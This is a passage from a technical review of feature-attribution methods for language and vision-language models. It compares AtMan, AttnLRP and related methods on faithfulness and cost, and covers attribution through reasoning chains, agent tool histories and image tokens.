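| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 (0.24) | 0.05 (0.09) |
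| GradCAM | 0.27 | −0.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.70) |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
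| CP-LRP, adapted for images | 6.06 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. GradCAM, in the version tested here, multiplies the last layer's attention weights by their gradients. Gradient-weighted rollout, the later and simpler method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, was not included in the AtMan paper's own tests. It did far better than AtMan on all three faithfulness tests.

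AtMan's best results are for question answering. On Mixtral, it has the highest overlap of all methods tested, although AttnLRP and gradient-weighted rollout more often rank an answer token first. On Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP and CP-LRP beat it on both measures.

In the Wikipedia test, Llama 2 had to predict the next word of an article from the preceding 512 tokens. AtMan clearly beat random scores but did far worse than AttnLRP. If we start from an empty context and insert AtMan's highest-scoring tokens first, the target's average logit is 4.06, compared with 3.74 for integrated gradients, 9.08 for AttnLRP and 2.31 for a random order. If we insert the lowest-scoring tokens first, a good method should keep the logit low. AtMan's average is then 0.76, compared with −0.31 for integrated gradients and −1.85 for AttnLRP. So AtMan was slightly better than integrated gradients at finding influential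 tokens but worse at identifying unimportant ones.

For the IMDB film reviews, Achtibat and colleagues added a classification layer to Llama 2 and trained only that layer. AtMan scored −0.20, below the random result, with a standard error of about 0.05 for each. A more detailed table in the paper's appendix gives −0.05 instead, which is indistinguishable from random. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but by either figure, AtMan's ranking contained no useful information about which words mattered.

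AtMan also did poorly on ImageNet photographs, scoring 0.70 on ViT-B-16 and 0.09 on the larger ViT-L-32, where AttnLRP scored 6.06. ViT-B-16's average logit was 5.57 when the regions AtMan scored highest were deleted first, compared with 4.71 when regions were deleted in random order. This may be because AtMan's high scores form connected areas, whereas random deletion leaves holes all over the picture. These results contrast with AtMan's success on OpenImages, although the models and tasks differ.

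Achtibat and colleagues had an interest in AttnLRP's success, but they treated AtMan more generously than its developers had treated rival methods. They tried different suppression strengths on part of each dataset and used the best. For Wikipedia, this was the strongest setting they tested, which multiplies attention scores by zero. A token still receives some attention at that setting, so the additive variant, which they didn't try, might have done better.

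### Why does question answering suit AtMan?

According to Achtibat and colleagues, AtMan and GradCAM do well at question answering but not at "unstructured tasks" such as next-word prediction and classification. When they tested AtMan on language models, they suppressed single tokens without also suppressing similar ones. This probably partly explains AtMan's results, because suppressing a single token misses evidence that is repeated elsewhere. A SQuAD answer usually occupies a few neighbouring tokens, whereas a film review can express its verdict in a dozen places.

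Next-word prediction poses a further difficulty. The next word often depends heavily on the last token of the prompt, whose influence AtMan may underestimate.

Repetition alone can't explain why AtMan did no better than random on IMDB. Leave-one-out has the same weakness, yet You et al. found that it clearly beat random deletion on IMDB reviews with BERT. Rounding may have contributed. Achtibat et al. ran their models in a 16-bit format that represents numbers between 4 and 8 only in steps of about 0.03. AtMan subtracts two results that are nearly equal when a token has little effect, so many of its scores for a long review could be rounding errors. Gradient methods avoid this subtraction. This explanation is untested, but repeating the experiment at higher numerical precision would check it.

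The table also doesn't separate the effect of the task from that of the measure, because Achtibat and colleagues tested plausibility on SQuAD and faithfulness on the other tasks. AtMan may work well for question answering, or it may just produce scores that look right to people.

In one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, Mixtral is given a passage about the Normans and asked "In what country is Normandy located?" It answers "France". AttnLRP gives "France" the highest score in the passage. AtMan does not pick it out, which Achtibat and colleagues count as a failure. But Mixtral could very probably answer without the passage, so the low score may be correct for contributive attribution. In another example, from Flan-T5-XL, AtMan scores a word in the question about as high as the first token of the answer. People would not mark that word as evidence, but changing the question could change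 the answer.

### A later test on Llama 3.1

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared AtMan with the paper's own method, MACS. It measured both plausibility and faithfulness on the same 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0, using Llama 3.1 8B. For each input token, MACS takes the largest attention weight from any head in each layer and multiplies these values across all layers. A small minimum value prevents one layer with very low attention from reducing the whole score to almost zero.

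Plausibility was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every answer token ranks above every other token. Each method ranked the tokens at every step of the response, and only its best-scoring step counted. Faithfulness was measured by deleting tokens in ranked order and in reverse order, then comparing the effects on perplexity, which rises as the text becomes less likely. A more negative difference between the two effects is better.

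| Method | Finding the answer | Difference in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | 0.003 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | −0.039 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | −0.021 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | −0.126 |
| MACS | 0.601 | −0.118 |

AtMan finds the answer much better than random scores or rollout, but it barely beats random scores in the faithfulness test. In a second faithfulness test, which compared the new output with the original wording, AtMan scored 0.055, rollout 0.082 and AttnLRP 0.323 (higher is better). AtMan is therefore also weak on question answering when the test measures faithfulness.

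The drop in plausibility from Achtibat and colleagues' results is harder to interpret, because both the measure and the model changed. Lan and colleagues also had to adapt AtMan's code to Llama 3.1. The right suppression strength varies between models, so if they kept the original setting, tuning it might have narrowed the gap. The test is also small, with 350 questions and one model.

AttnLRP has since done well on harder tasks. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 failures in instruction following, programming, mathematics and AI agent tasks. It reported that changing the tokens ranked highest by either AttnLRP or CP-LRP fixed all 60, while plain gradients failed in some cases. The comparison did not include AtMan.

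### Memory and time

The abstract of the AtMan paper promises explanations "at almost no extra cost". This is roughly true of memory but not of time.

Gradient methods need extra memory because they must keep intermediate results from every layer for the backward run. A forward run alone can discard each layer's results as it goes. Deiseroth and colleagues measured memory use on a single processor with 80 GB of memory, using prompts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. AtMan used about as much memory as a plain forward run, while Chefer's method used more than twice as much. Even input-times-gradient, which needs only the gradient at the input, used over 50% more than a forward run and ran out of memory before reaching a model with 34 billion parameters.

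AtMan needs one run for each token it scores, so scoring a whole prompt of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 runs. In a more typical case, scoring the 144 image tokens in a prompt of about 165 tokens took 1 to 3 seconds of computing time, roughly ten times as long as Chefer's method. The software processed 16 suppressed versions of the prompt at once, so it needed only nine batches. But larger batches use more memory, and the figure of almost no extra memory is for processing one version at a time. Spreading the runs over more processors shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

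Achtibat and colleagues reply that gradient methods can also save memory through checkpointing, which stores the results of only some layers and recomputes the others when the backward run needs them. Memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers, so a model with 64 layers stores about 8 sets of results instead of 64. AttnLRP with checkpointing takes two forward runs and one backward run, whatever the length of the prompt. A backward run usually takes about as much computation as two forward runs, so the total equals about four forward runs, compared with 1,000 for AtMan on a 1,000-token prompt.

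Checkpointing doesn't entirely remove AtMan's memory advantage. On four processors with 160 GB of memory in total, Achtibat and colleagues could run a method like AtMan on Llama 2 70B with its full context of 4,096 tokens, but AttnLRP ran out of memory even with checkpointing. Scoring every token of that context with AtMan would take 4,096 runs of the 70-billion-parameter model, so most users would have to score sentences or paragraphs instead.

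The comparison also depends on how many answer tokens the user wants to explain separately. Each of AtMan's runs gives a new probability for every token of the answer, so the same runs can produce separate scores for each token. A gradient method needs a separate backward run for each one. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer, that is 300 backward runs, equivalent to about 600 forward runs, compared with AtMan's 1,000. A gradient method needs only one backward run if one set of scores for the whole answer is enough.

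A plain forward run also uses less memory now than in these comparisons, because FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, never stores the full table of attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues couldn't use it because AtMan, AttnLRP and rollout all need those weights. On long prompts, AtMan may therefore need considerably more memory than an ordinary run with current software. The additive variant might avoid this, since some fast implementations accept a number to add to each attention score.

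Newer methods such as AT2, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, avoid running the model once per token by estimating influence from attention weights. *RIFT* (2026) does the same, and checks its scores by replacing each token in turn and rerunning the model each time. On eight of nine datasets, its scores predicted the effects of replacement significantly better than the strongest single attention weight did, though the difference was small for a base version of Qwen3.

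## How can a long answer or a chain of reasoning be attributed?

Most tests so far cover explanations of a single word or a short answer. Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and each token depends on the prompt and on every token before it. If the last line of the reasoning states the result, the model can copy its answer from there. A method that measures direct influence then attributes the answer mostly to that line, and little of it to the part of the prompt that led to the result.

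Pan, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026). They had Qwen3 8B find several facts scattered through a long text, with and without written reasoning, and used AttnLRP to attribute its correct answers. As the reasoning got longer, the reasoning's share of the total score rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. Because that ranking excluded the model's own tokens, the drop shows that AttnLRP became worse at identifying which parts of the prompt mattered, as well as giving the prompt less of the total score.

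### Choosing the target

The usual target is the log-probability of the text that the model actually wrote:

F = Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum, whereas AtMan averages over the tokens. Both rank the sources in the same order for any one target, so dividing by the number of tokens matters only when someone compares targets of different lengths.

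Both versions can hide a source's effect on the token the user cares about. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains a date. Removing one source lowers the log-probability of the date by 4 and changes nothing else. Removing another source, which sets the tone, lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.3, or 6 in total. The second source ranks higher, so a user who wants to know where the date came from can select only the date as the target.

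Both versions also hold the earlier part of the answer fixed. Suppose one sentence in the prompt gives Lyon as the location of an office, and the model writes "The office is in Lyon. Visitors should take the train to Lyon." If we remove the prompt sentence but keep the first sentence of the answer, the probability of the second sentence might fall only from 0.90 to 0.88. If the model instead generated the whole answer again without the prompt sentence, it would probably not mention Lyon. The small drop correctly measures the prompt sentence's direct influence on the second sentence of the answer, but leaves out its indirect influence through the first.

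Taking the whole response as the target recovers some of this, because the first mention of Lyon depends directly on the prompt. But the scores then also reflect every digression and abandoned idea in the reasoning, not just the answer.

The alternative is to have the model generate new continuations. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures a reasoning sentence's importance by comparing final answers across 100 continuations, some of which follow the original sentence and some a sentence with a different meaning. This includes indirect influence and ignores changes in wording that leave the answer the same. But it takes a lot of compute, since 150 sentences of reasoning would need 15,000 continuations. Even with 100 continuations per sentence, the estimated frequency of an answer that appears half the time would still have a standard error of five percentage points.

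A free-form answer may have no single final result to compare. The text-only version of LIME that Rezaee and colleagues tested instead measures how similar the new text is to the original. The result depends on the similarity measure, which may treat "sales fell to 30 million" and "sales fell to 13 million" as nearly the same. Two runs on the same prompt can also differ by chance.

### Following influence back through the text

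A cheaper way to include indirect influence is to keep the original text and combine direct scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this with a method called CAGE:

1. They use an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, both in the prompt and in the model's own text.
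2. They replace negative scores with zero and divide each sentence's incoming scores by their sum, so that they become shares that add up to 1.
3. They multiply the shares along every path from the prompt to the target and add up the results.

Suppose an attribution method assigns 0.8 of an answer to a reasoning step and 0.2 to sentence C of the prompt. It assigns 0.75 of that step to sentence A and 0.25 to sentence B.

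| Prompt sentence | Direct share | Share through the reasoning step | Composed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Direct attribution would report only C, although most of the answer's support comes from A. If the matrix A contains all the shares, the composed shares for every sentence are

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

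where A² covers paths with one sentence in between, A³ covers paths with two, and so on. The series ends because text can depend only on earlier text. The arithmetic resembles attention rollout, but it follows influence from sentence to sentence instead of from layer to layer.

Multiplying shares assumes that the answer uses every part of the step in proportion. Suppose the step reads "Ana is 34 and lives in Porto", with her age from A and her city from B. If the answer depends only on the city, B should get all the credit that passes through the step, but multiplying still gives A three quarters of it. Multiplying also ignores interactions, such as when the model needs both A and B to write the step.

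The normalisation also assumes that earlier text fully accounts for each sentence. Raw scores of 3 and 1 become 0.75 and 0.25, and so do scores of 0.03 and 0.01. If the model wrote a step almost entirely from what it learned in training, the prompt would still receive full credit for it. Negative influence disappears as well. Walker and Ewetz defend both choices by showing that without them, values can grow out of control or cancel out along the paths.

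Researchers also use the term "attribution graph" for graphs of a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the network. Such a graph might show that a feature for "French city" in one layer activates a feature for "Lyon" in a later one. CAGE's graphs contain only pieces of text, and their arrows show estimated influence between those pieces. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

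### How well does composing the scores work?

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They used three datasets:

- MorehopQA has questions that require combining several facts from a passage.
- Facts gives the model nine claims from Wikipedia and has it list three, and the target is the last two.
- Math consists of word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in.

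They applied CAGE to five existing methods, including integrated gradients and removing one sentence at a time. For each, they compared CAGE with adding up the direct scores for the prompt, and measured faithfulness with two versions of the deletion curve.

On MorehopQA and Facts, CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons using the two 8-billion-parameter models, by 11% on average. It also did better in all 40 comparisons using the smaller models on those datasets, and in all 40 on Math, where the average gain was 16%.

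This is good evidence that earlier output carries useful information about the prompt, but it is weaker than the number of wins suggests, because the comparisons reuse the same examples and the two measures overlap. The gains also vary greatly. For Qwen 3 8B with sentence removal, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) fell from 0.305 to 0.230 on MorehopQA. With a method that measures changes in the whole next-token distribution, it fell only from 0.185 to 0.184 on Facts.

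On Math, Walker and Ewetz also checked whether the scores covered all the relevant sentences, and CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons. This measure counts a sentence as covered only if its share is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. It therefore penalizes a method that correctly gives one sentence much more weight than the others.

Their tests of dropping the normalisation gave mixed results, although they report that it consistently makes the results worse. Dropping it worsened the result for sentence removal on Qwen 3 8B, where the area rose from 0.186 to 0.212. For attention multiplied by integrated gradients, however, the area fell slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346. These tests used only 100 examples.

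### Attributing thousands of tokens

CAGE needs scores for every generated sentence, which is slow for long reasoning. Pan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain a single 5,000-token response. Their method, FlashTrace, treats a whole span of output as one target. An attention head sends the same value vector from a source token to every later position, varying only its weight. If three target tokens give a source weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the source's total contribution is 0.6 times that vector, so the software needs to process the vector only once.

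FlashTrace first attributes the answer. It then weights the reasoning tokens by their scores to form a new target, attributes that target to earlier text, and repeats this for a few rounds. Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace is over 130 times as fast as existing methods. Because it adds up contributions to different target tokens, contributions that point in opposite directions could cancel out.

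A few rounds may also miss evidence that spreads along many weak paths. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's reasoning about a picture depends on an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd. The formula is the same series as CAGE's, except that it normalises the scores differently and can give longer paths less weight. The example illustrates why the number of paths can change a ranking, but one selected picture can't show how often this matters.

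DeltaTrace runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with all the source tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker. It then divides the difference in log-probability among the tokens in one backward pass, without composing separate scores for each piece of text. The backward pass uses the average slope between the two runs, rather than the slope at one point as ordinary gradients do. This deals with saturation, as integrated gradients does, but doesn't require gradients at points in between.

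When both factors of a product change, DeltaTrace splits the change in the product between them by multiplying each factor's change by the average of the other factor's old and new values. For example, if an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the value it multiplies rises from 2 to 4, their product rises by 1.6, from 0.4 to 2.0. DeltaTrace assigns 0.9 of that increase to the weight and 0.7 to the value. The final scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured change.

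Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace and five other methods on Qwen3-8B. The table shows four of the 13 tasks. "Evidence found" is the share of annotated evidence among the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. A smaller deletion area is better.

| Task | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace | Deletion area, FlashTrace | Deletion area, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
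| Retrieve two values of one key | 53.5% | 77.8% | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| Retrieve eight different keys | 7.7% | 13.6% | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Follow a variable through four assignments | 68.3% | 71.3% | 0.110 | 0.101 |
| Mathematics problems | not tested | not tested | 0.349 | 0.232 |

DeltaTrace had the smallest deletion area on 10 tasks and lost to FlashTrace on the three that involve several keys. On those three, DeltaTrace found more of the annotated evidence than FlashTrace but predicted the effect of deletion less well, so the more plausible attributions were again less faithful. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace had a smaller deletion area than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks.

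The deletion test favours DeltaTrace because both replace tokens with the same end-of-text marker and measure the log-probability of the same stored response. The model also never writes new reasoning during the test, so the test can't show whether the model would have reached a different answer without the deleted tokens.

### Scoring every reasoning step

Understanding a chain of reasoning may require scores between its steps as well as scores for the prompt. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) removes each prompt sentence and reasoning step in turn and records the average log-probability of every later step. One run gives results for all later steps, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. A linear model then turns the results into a score for every pair.

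AttriCoT was compared with a masking method from *Thought Anchors* and with asking a language model to rank the steps. Across four reasoning models and five datasets, AttriCoT almost always did best at finding steps whose removal lowered the log-probability of later ones. But AttriCoT is designed to estimate this change in log-probability, while the masking method measures changes in the whole next-token distribution, so AttriCoT's lead is partly due to the choice of test.

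The scores suggest that models depend heavily on the prompt when they start reasoning, less as they continue, and more again in the middle to late part. Wei and colleagues interpret the later rise as the model checking its answer against the problem, but they haven't yet tested this.

To reduce computation, they also tried setting the attention to a step to zero in a single transformer block. On grade-school mathematics problems with a DeepSeek model based on Llama 8B, the best score for this method was 107, compared with 231 for removing the text. AtMan's developers had likewise found that changing one layer was not enough. *Thought Anchors* comes closer to AtMan's approach by suppressing attention to one sentence and measuring the effect on the tokens of each later sentence. It reports that the most influential sentences typically make plans or reconsider an earlier step.

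Token-level results can look much less sensible. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) examined how a suggestion in the prompt influenced two models' answers. The highest scores fell mostly on spaces, punctuation and words from the question, not on words such as "Analyze" or "answer" in the reasoning. The models may pass information through these tokens, but the pattern could also be an artefact of the scoring method. Scoring whole sentences makes such results easier to read but doesn't show which explanation is right.

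### Agents with long tool histories

AI agents make the chain longer because they call external tools, such as a booking database, and use the results many turns later. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim depends on an earlier decision that the customer was eligible. That decision combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record the agent had found using the customer's ID. Direct attribution gives its highest score to the latest tool result, which only confirms that the booking was cancelled.

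Tokengeist scores all earlier turns and keeps the top three. If one of these is the agent's own message, the method attributes that message the same way, stopping when it reaches a message from the user or the system. For a tool result, it goes back to the message in which the agent called the tool, since the model didn't write the result. It reports a network of sources but, unlike CAGE, doesn't multiply shares along the paths to calculate how much each source contributed overall.

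Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,592 statements from conversations in which agents use tools, using four open models to compute the scores. Direct attribution found 11–38% of the original sources, while Tokengeist found 82–94%. The improvement comes mainly from tracing back repeatedly. With repeated tracing, even a scorer that only compares the meaning of texts found 76.5% of the sources in airline and retail conversations, up from 39.8%. That scorer was much worse at finding the correct links between turns. Attention-based scores did better at this, and ContextCite came close to them.

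These figures don't directly measure contributive attribution, because the reference networks show where information appears to come from, not what influenced the agent. Language models drew the networks, and people checked a sample of them. In the airline and retail conversations, the attention weights also came from smaller models rather than from GPT-4.1, which wrote the agent's messages. When Tang and colleagues had models attribute conversations that the models themselves had generated, tracing back repeatedly still performed best. Someone investigating an agent's mistake could therefore use the method to find the turns worth checking, then remove or change them and run the agent again to test whether they caused the mistake.

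## What changes when the input or output is an image?

An image passes through a separate network before reaching the language model, while the words in a prompt go in directly. An attribution score for an image token therefore applies to the information that network encoded in the token, which may differ from what the corresponding part of the image shows.

### How a picture becomes tokens

Vision-language models are language models that accept pictures as well as text. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is one of the simplest. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, describe how it processes a picture and a question:

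1. The software makes the picture square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches.
2. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector. The encoder is itself a transformer, but it has no causal mask, so every patch can draw on every other patch.
3. A small network called an adapter converts these vectors into the format of the language model's own token vectors.
4. The language model receives the 576 converted vectors, followed by the tokens of the question, and writes its answer.

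The newer InternVL-3.5 cuts a large picture into tiles, encodes each tile separately and adds a small copy of the whole picture. An object therefore has tokens in both the tiles and the small copy, and leave-one-out misses this kind of repeated evidence. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, replaced an object's tokens with an average image vector and checked whether the model still listed the object. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points when they replaced only the tokens in the tiles, by 9.5 when they replaced only those in the small copy, and by 50.1 when they replaced both.

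According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL's image encoder supplies the image tokens' input vectors and also feeds intermediate results into the language model's early layers. Replacing an image token's input vector doesn't remove those intermediate results. AtMan's suppression should weaken the influence of both, because it acts in every layer.

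### Where the evidence ends up

A heat map shows each token's score on the image patch the token came from. But the encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the vector for a patch of sky may contain information about a panda elsewhere in the picture. If the language model uses that vector, a high score for the sky is faithful to the language model but misleads a reader who wants to locate the panda.

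Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found an extreme case of this in DINOv2, a vision encoder from Meta. About 2% of its patches, mostly in uniform background areas, had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. To find out what these vectors contained, the researchers trained simple classifiers on one vector at a time. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the picture 41.7% of the time from an ordinary vector and 22.8% of the time from a long one. But they identified the type of aircraft in a photograph only 17.1% of the time from an ordinary vector, compared with 79.1% from a long one.

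Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder stores information about the whole picture in patches that have little content of their own. When they trained encoders with a few extra tokens, called registers, to hold this information, the long vectors disappeared from the patches.

Vision-language models don't necessarily get most of their evidence from such vectors. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced different groups of image tokens after the encoder and compared the effects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

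| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B, listing the object | LLaVA-1.5 7B, locating it | InternVL-3.5 8B, listing the object | InternVL-3.5 8B, locating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 35.3 | 83.3 | 72.6 |
| The object's own tokens | 19.4 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 11.3 |
| A similar number, chosen by integrated gradients | 44.0 | 15.8 | 71.0 | 16.2 |
| A similar number, chosen at random | 56.6 | 35.1 | 83.0 | 70.5 |
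| The few unusually long vectors | 59.5 | 35.1 | 83.4 | 72.6 |

So most of the evidence about an object stays at the object's own position, and the long vectors hardly matter for these tasks. The table also tests the faithfulness of integrated gradients, which found influential tokens but missed many of the most important ones.

However, some evidence does move between patches. Neo and colleagues used only photographs in which LLaVA-1.5 stopped recognising an object when they covered it with noise. When they instead left the pixels unchanged and replaced the object's tokens after the encoder, the model still mentioned the object in two thirds of its descriptions. Replacing the neighbouring tokens as well reduced this to 28%. The encoder had probably copied information about the object into the tokens for surrounding patches, so a heat map can be off by about a patch even when the attribution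 method works perfectly.

### Attention sinks in pictures

The language model also adds a distortion. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 attends strongly to the same few background patches whichever word it is processing. The vectors of these patches have extreme values in the same dimensions as the vector of the start-of-text token, a well-known attention sink. Blocking attention from the text to these patches had little effect on the model's performance, while blocking attention to the same number of random patches made it much worse.

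*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this test mixed two kinds of sink. Some arise inside the language model, while others are the encoder's long vectors, which have their extreme values in different places. Both kinds receive seven or eight times as much attention as an ordinary image token. Models given only the encoder's long vectors did well on questions about simple scenes as a whole. Removing those vectors helped with questions about details. This fits the table above, since listing and locating particular objects depends on details.

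*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models. It counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times its equal share of the attention to the picture. In seven of the models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of that attention. The language model seems to affect this share more than the encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder but have different language models, and sinks received 2% of the attention in the first and 24% in the second.

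The keys of these sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text's sink. Zhang and colleagues removed the component in that direction from the keys and left the queries and values unchanged. In four of the seven models, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the attention returned to the text's sink instead of spreading over the picture. Before the change, the image token with the most attention never lay on the object in question. Afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of the pictures, depending on the model.

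In the other three models, which belong to the Gemma-4 family, most layers can attend only to nearby tokens. The question's tokens therefore can't attend to the text's sink in those layers, and a few image tokens take its place. These image tokens carry content that the model uses, and changing their keys changed the output noticeably. Whether a heavily attended background patch carries content the model uses may therefore depend on the model.

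AtMan has an advantage over attention maps here because it measures a token's effect instead of the attention it receives. An empty sink should get a low score unless suppressing it releases attention that disturbs the rest of the computation. Sinks might explain why single-token suppression often marks patches at the edge of a picture. Deiseroth and colleagues suspected that information accumulates there as the layers process the picture, but they didn't test this.

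### AtMan on harder questions about pictures

AtMan can score the words of a question and the patches of a picture in the same set of runs. In one example from Deiseroth and colleagues, a model asked about the colour of a bathtub answers "white". The high scores fall on the words "tub" and "color" and on one edge of the tub in the photograph. The researchers found that such joint explanations work less well for yes-or-no answers.

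A counting example shows how much the choice of target matters. The model correctly counts two animals, but they don't show up clearly in the map for the answer "two". They do in the map for the word "animals" in the prompt, which AtMan produces without extra runs. But if the same formula produced both maps, the second explains why "animals" was a likely word at that point, not why the model answered "two". Choosing a map afterwards because it looks right favours plausibility over faithfulness.

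Deiseroth and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on 10,000 questions from GQA, a dataset about the objects in photographs and how they relate. One question is whether a man is riding a horse, when he is riding a bike. AtMan highlights the man at one position in the question and the bike at another. Over the whole test, its precision against the boxes that mark the relevant objects was 52.4%, compared with 33.3% for integrated gradients. Its recall was slightly lower, at 24.3% compared with 27.0%.

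These figures measure plausibility and, as with the OpenImages results, the precision means little unless we know how much of the average picture the boxes cover. The smallest version of MAGMA also answers only 47.4% of GQA questions correctly, and when it is wrong, a faithful map may well highlight areas outside the boxes.

Prompt order makes such questions harder still. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that under a causal mask, image tokens can't attend to a question that comes after them. If a picture contains three dogs and the question asks about the one beside the chair, the model has to process all three before it receives the words that single one out.

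### Did the answer come from the picture?

Most bathtubs are white, so a model could answer "white" without using the photograph at all. Attribution can reveal this if it covers the question as well as the picture. High scores for "tub" and "color" with almost none for the image would suggest that the wording produced the answer. But low scores for single patches are weak evidence, since many patches may show the same white surface. A better test removes the whole picture:

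effect of the picture = log p(answer | picture, question) − log p(answer | blank picture, question)

If "white" has a probability of 0.80 with the photograph and 0.76 with a grey rectangle, the effect is only 0.05. The model didn't need the photograph for this answer, but that doesn't mean it ignores photographs in general. We could find out by showing it a green bathtub and checking whether it still answers "white".

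*Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models described empty images. A model may also name an object because of its surroundings, such as a keyboard because there is a monitor. To guard against such guesses, Schaumlöffel and colleagues painted the background over each object and kept only cases in which the model then failed to find it. Of 6,403 objects, 2,248 passed this check for all three of their models. The rest were not all guesses, since the models also missed some objects in the original photographs.

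### Faithfulness tests on recent models

Researchers now use deletion and insertion tests on vision-language models too, usually by blurring or blanking parts of the picture. Yuan and colleagues blur the highest-scoring regions first, in up to 20 steps, and run a second version that also alters the question's tokens. Comparing the two versions can show whether an answer depended more on the picture or on the wording.

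Blurring changes the image before it reaches the encoder, whereas AtMan suppresses tokens after the encoder. A map that correctly identifies the vectors the language model used could therefore do badly on a blurring test if the information in those vectors came from other patches. Altering pixels also requires more computation. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that each altered image may have to go through the encoder as well as the language model.

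Attention rollout does badly on images, as it did on text. In *GLIMPSE* (2025), the area under the deletion curve for the top 30% of patches was 0.901 for rollout and 0.723 for raw attention, where lower is better. Raw attention also did better on the insertion test, where higher is better, scoring 0.249 to rollout's 0.133.

*Saliency-R1* (2026) compared its method with AttnLRP, GradCAM, rollout and others on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets, and reports that it matched or beat them. On picture captions, its deletion score was 5.5% lower than the next best after removing 5% of the pixels, but only 2.6% lower after removing 30%. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) reports that its method did best on all four models it tested, including Qwen2-VL-2B. Each comparison comes from the developers of the winning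 method, and *Saliency-R1* doesn't list AtMan among the methods it compared, so these comparisons can't show how AtMan would do on current models.

Both *GLIMPSE* and *Saliency-R1* rescale the log-probability of the response. *Saliency-R1* sets it to 1 for the original image and 0 for a blank one, which makes scores comparable across images. The scores become unreliable when the model can produce the response from the text alone. The log-probabilities for the original and blank images are then almost equal, and dividing by their difference turns small fluctuations into large scores.

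### When the output is a picture

With an image generator, the prompt is text and the target is a region of the picture. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it over many steps. At each step, cross-attention layers link the unfinished picture to the prompt, using a query from each position in the picture and a key from each word. The attention weights that all positions give to one word form a map of that word over the picture.

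Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these maps into a single heat map for each word. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) writes the calculation as an average over H attention heads and T steps:

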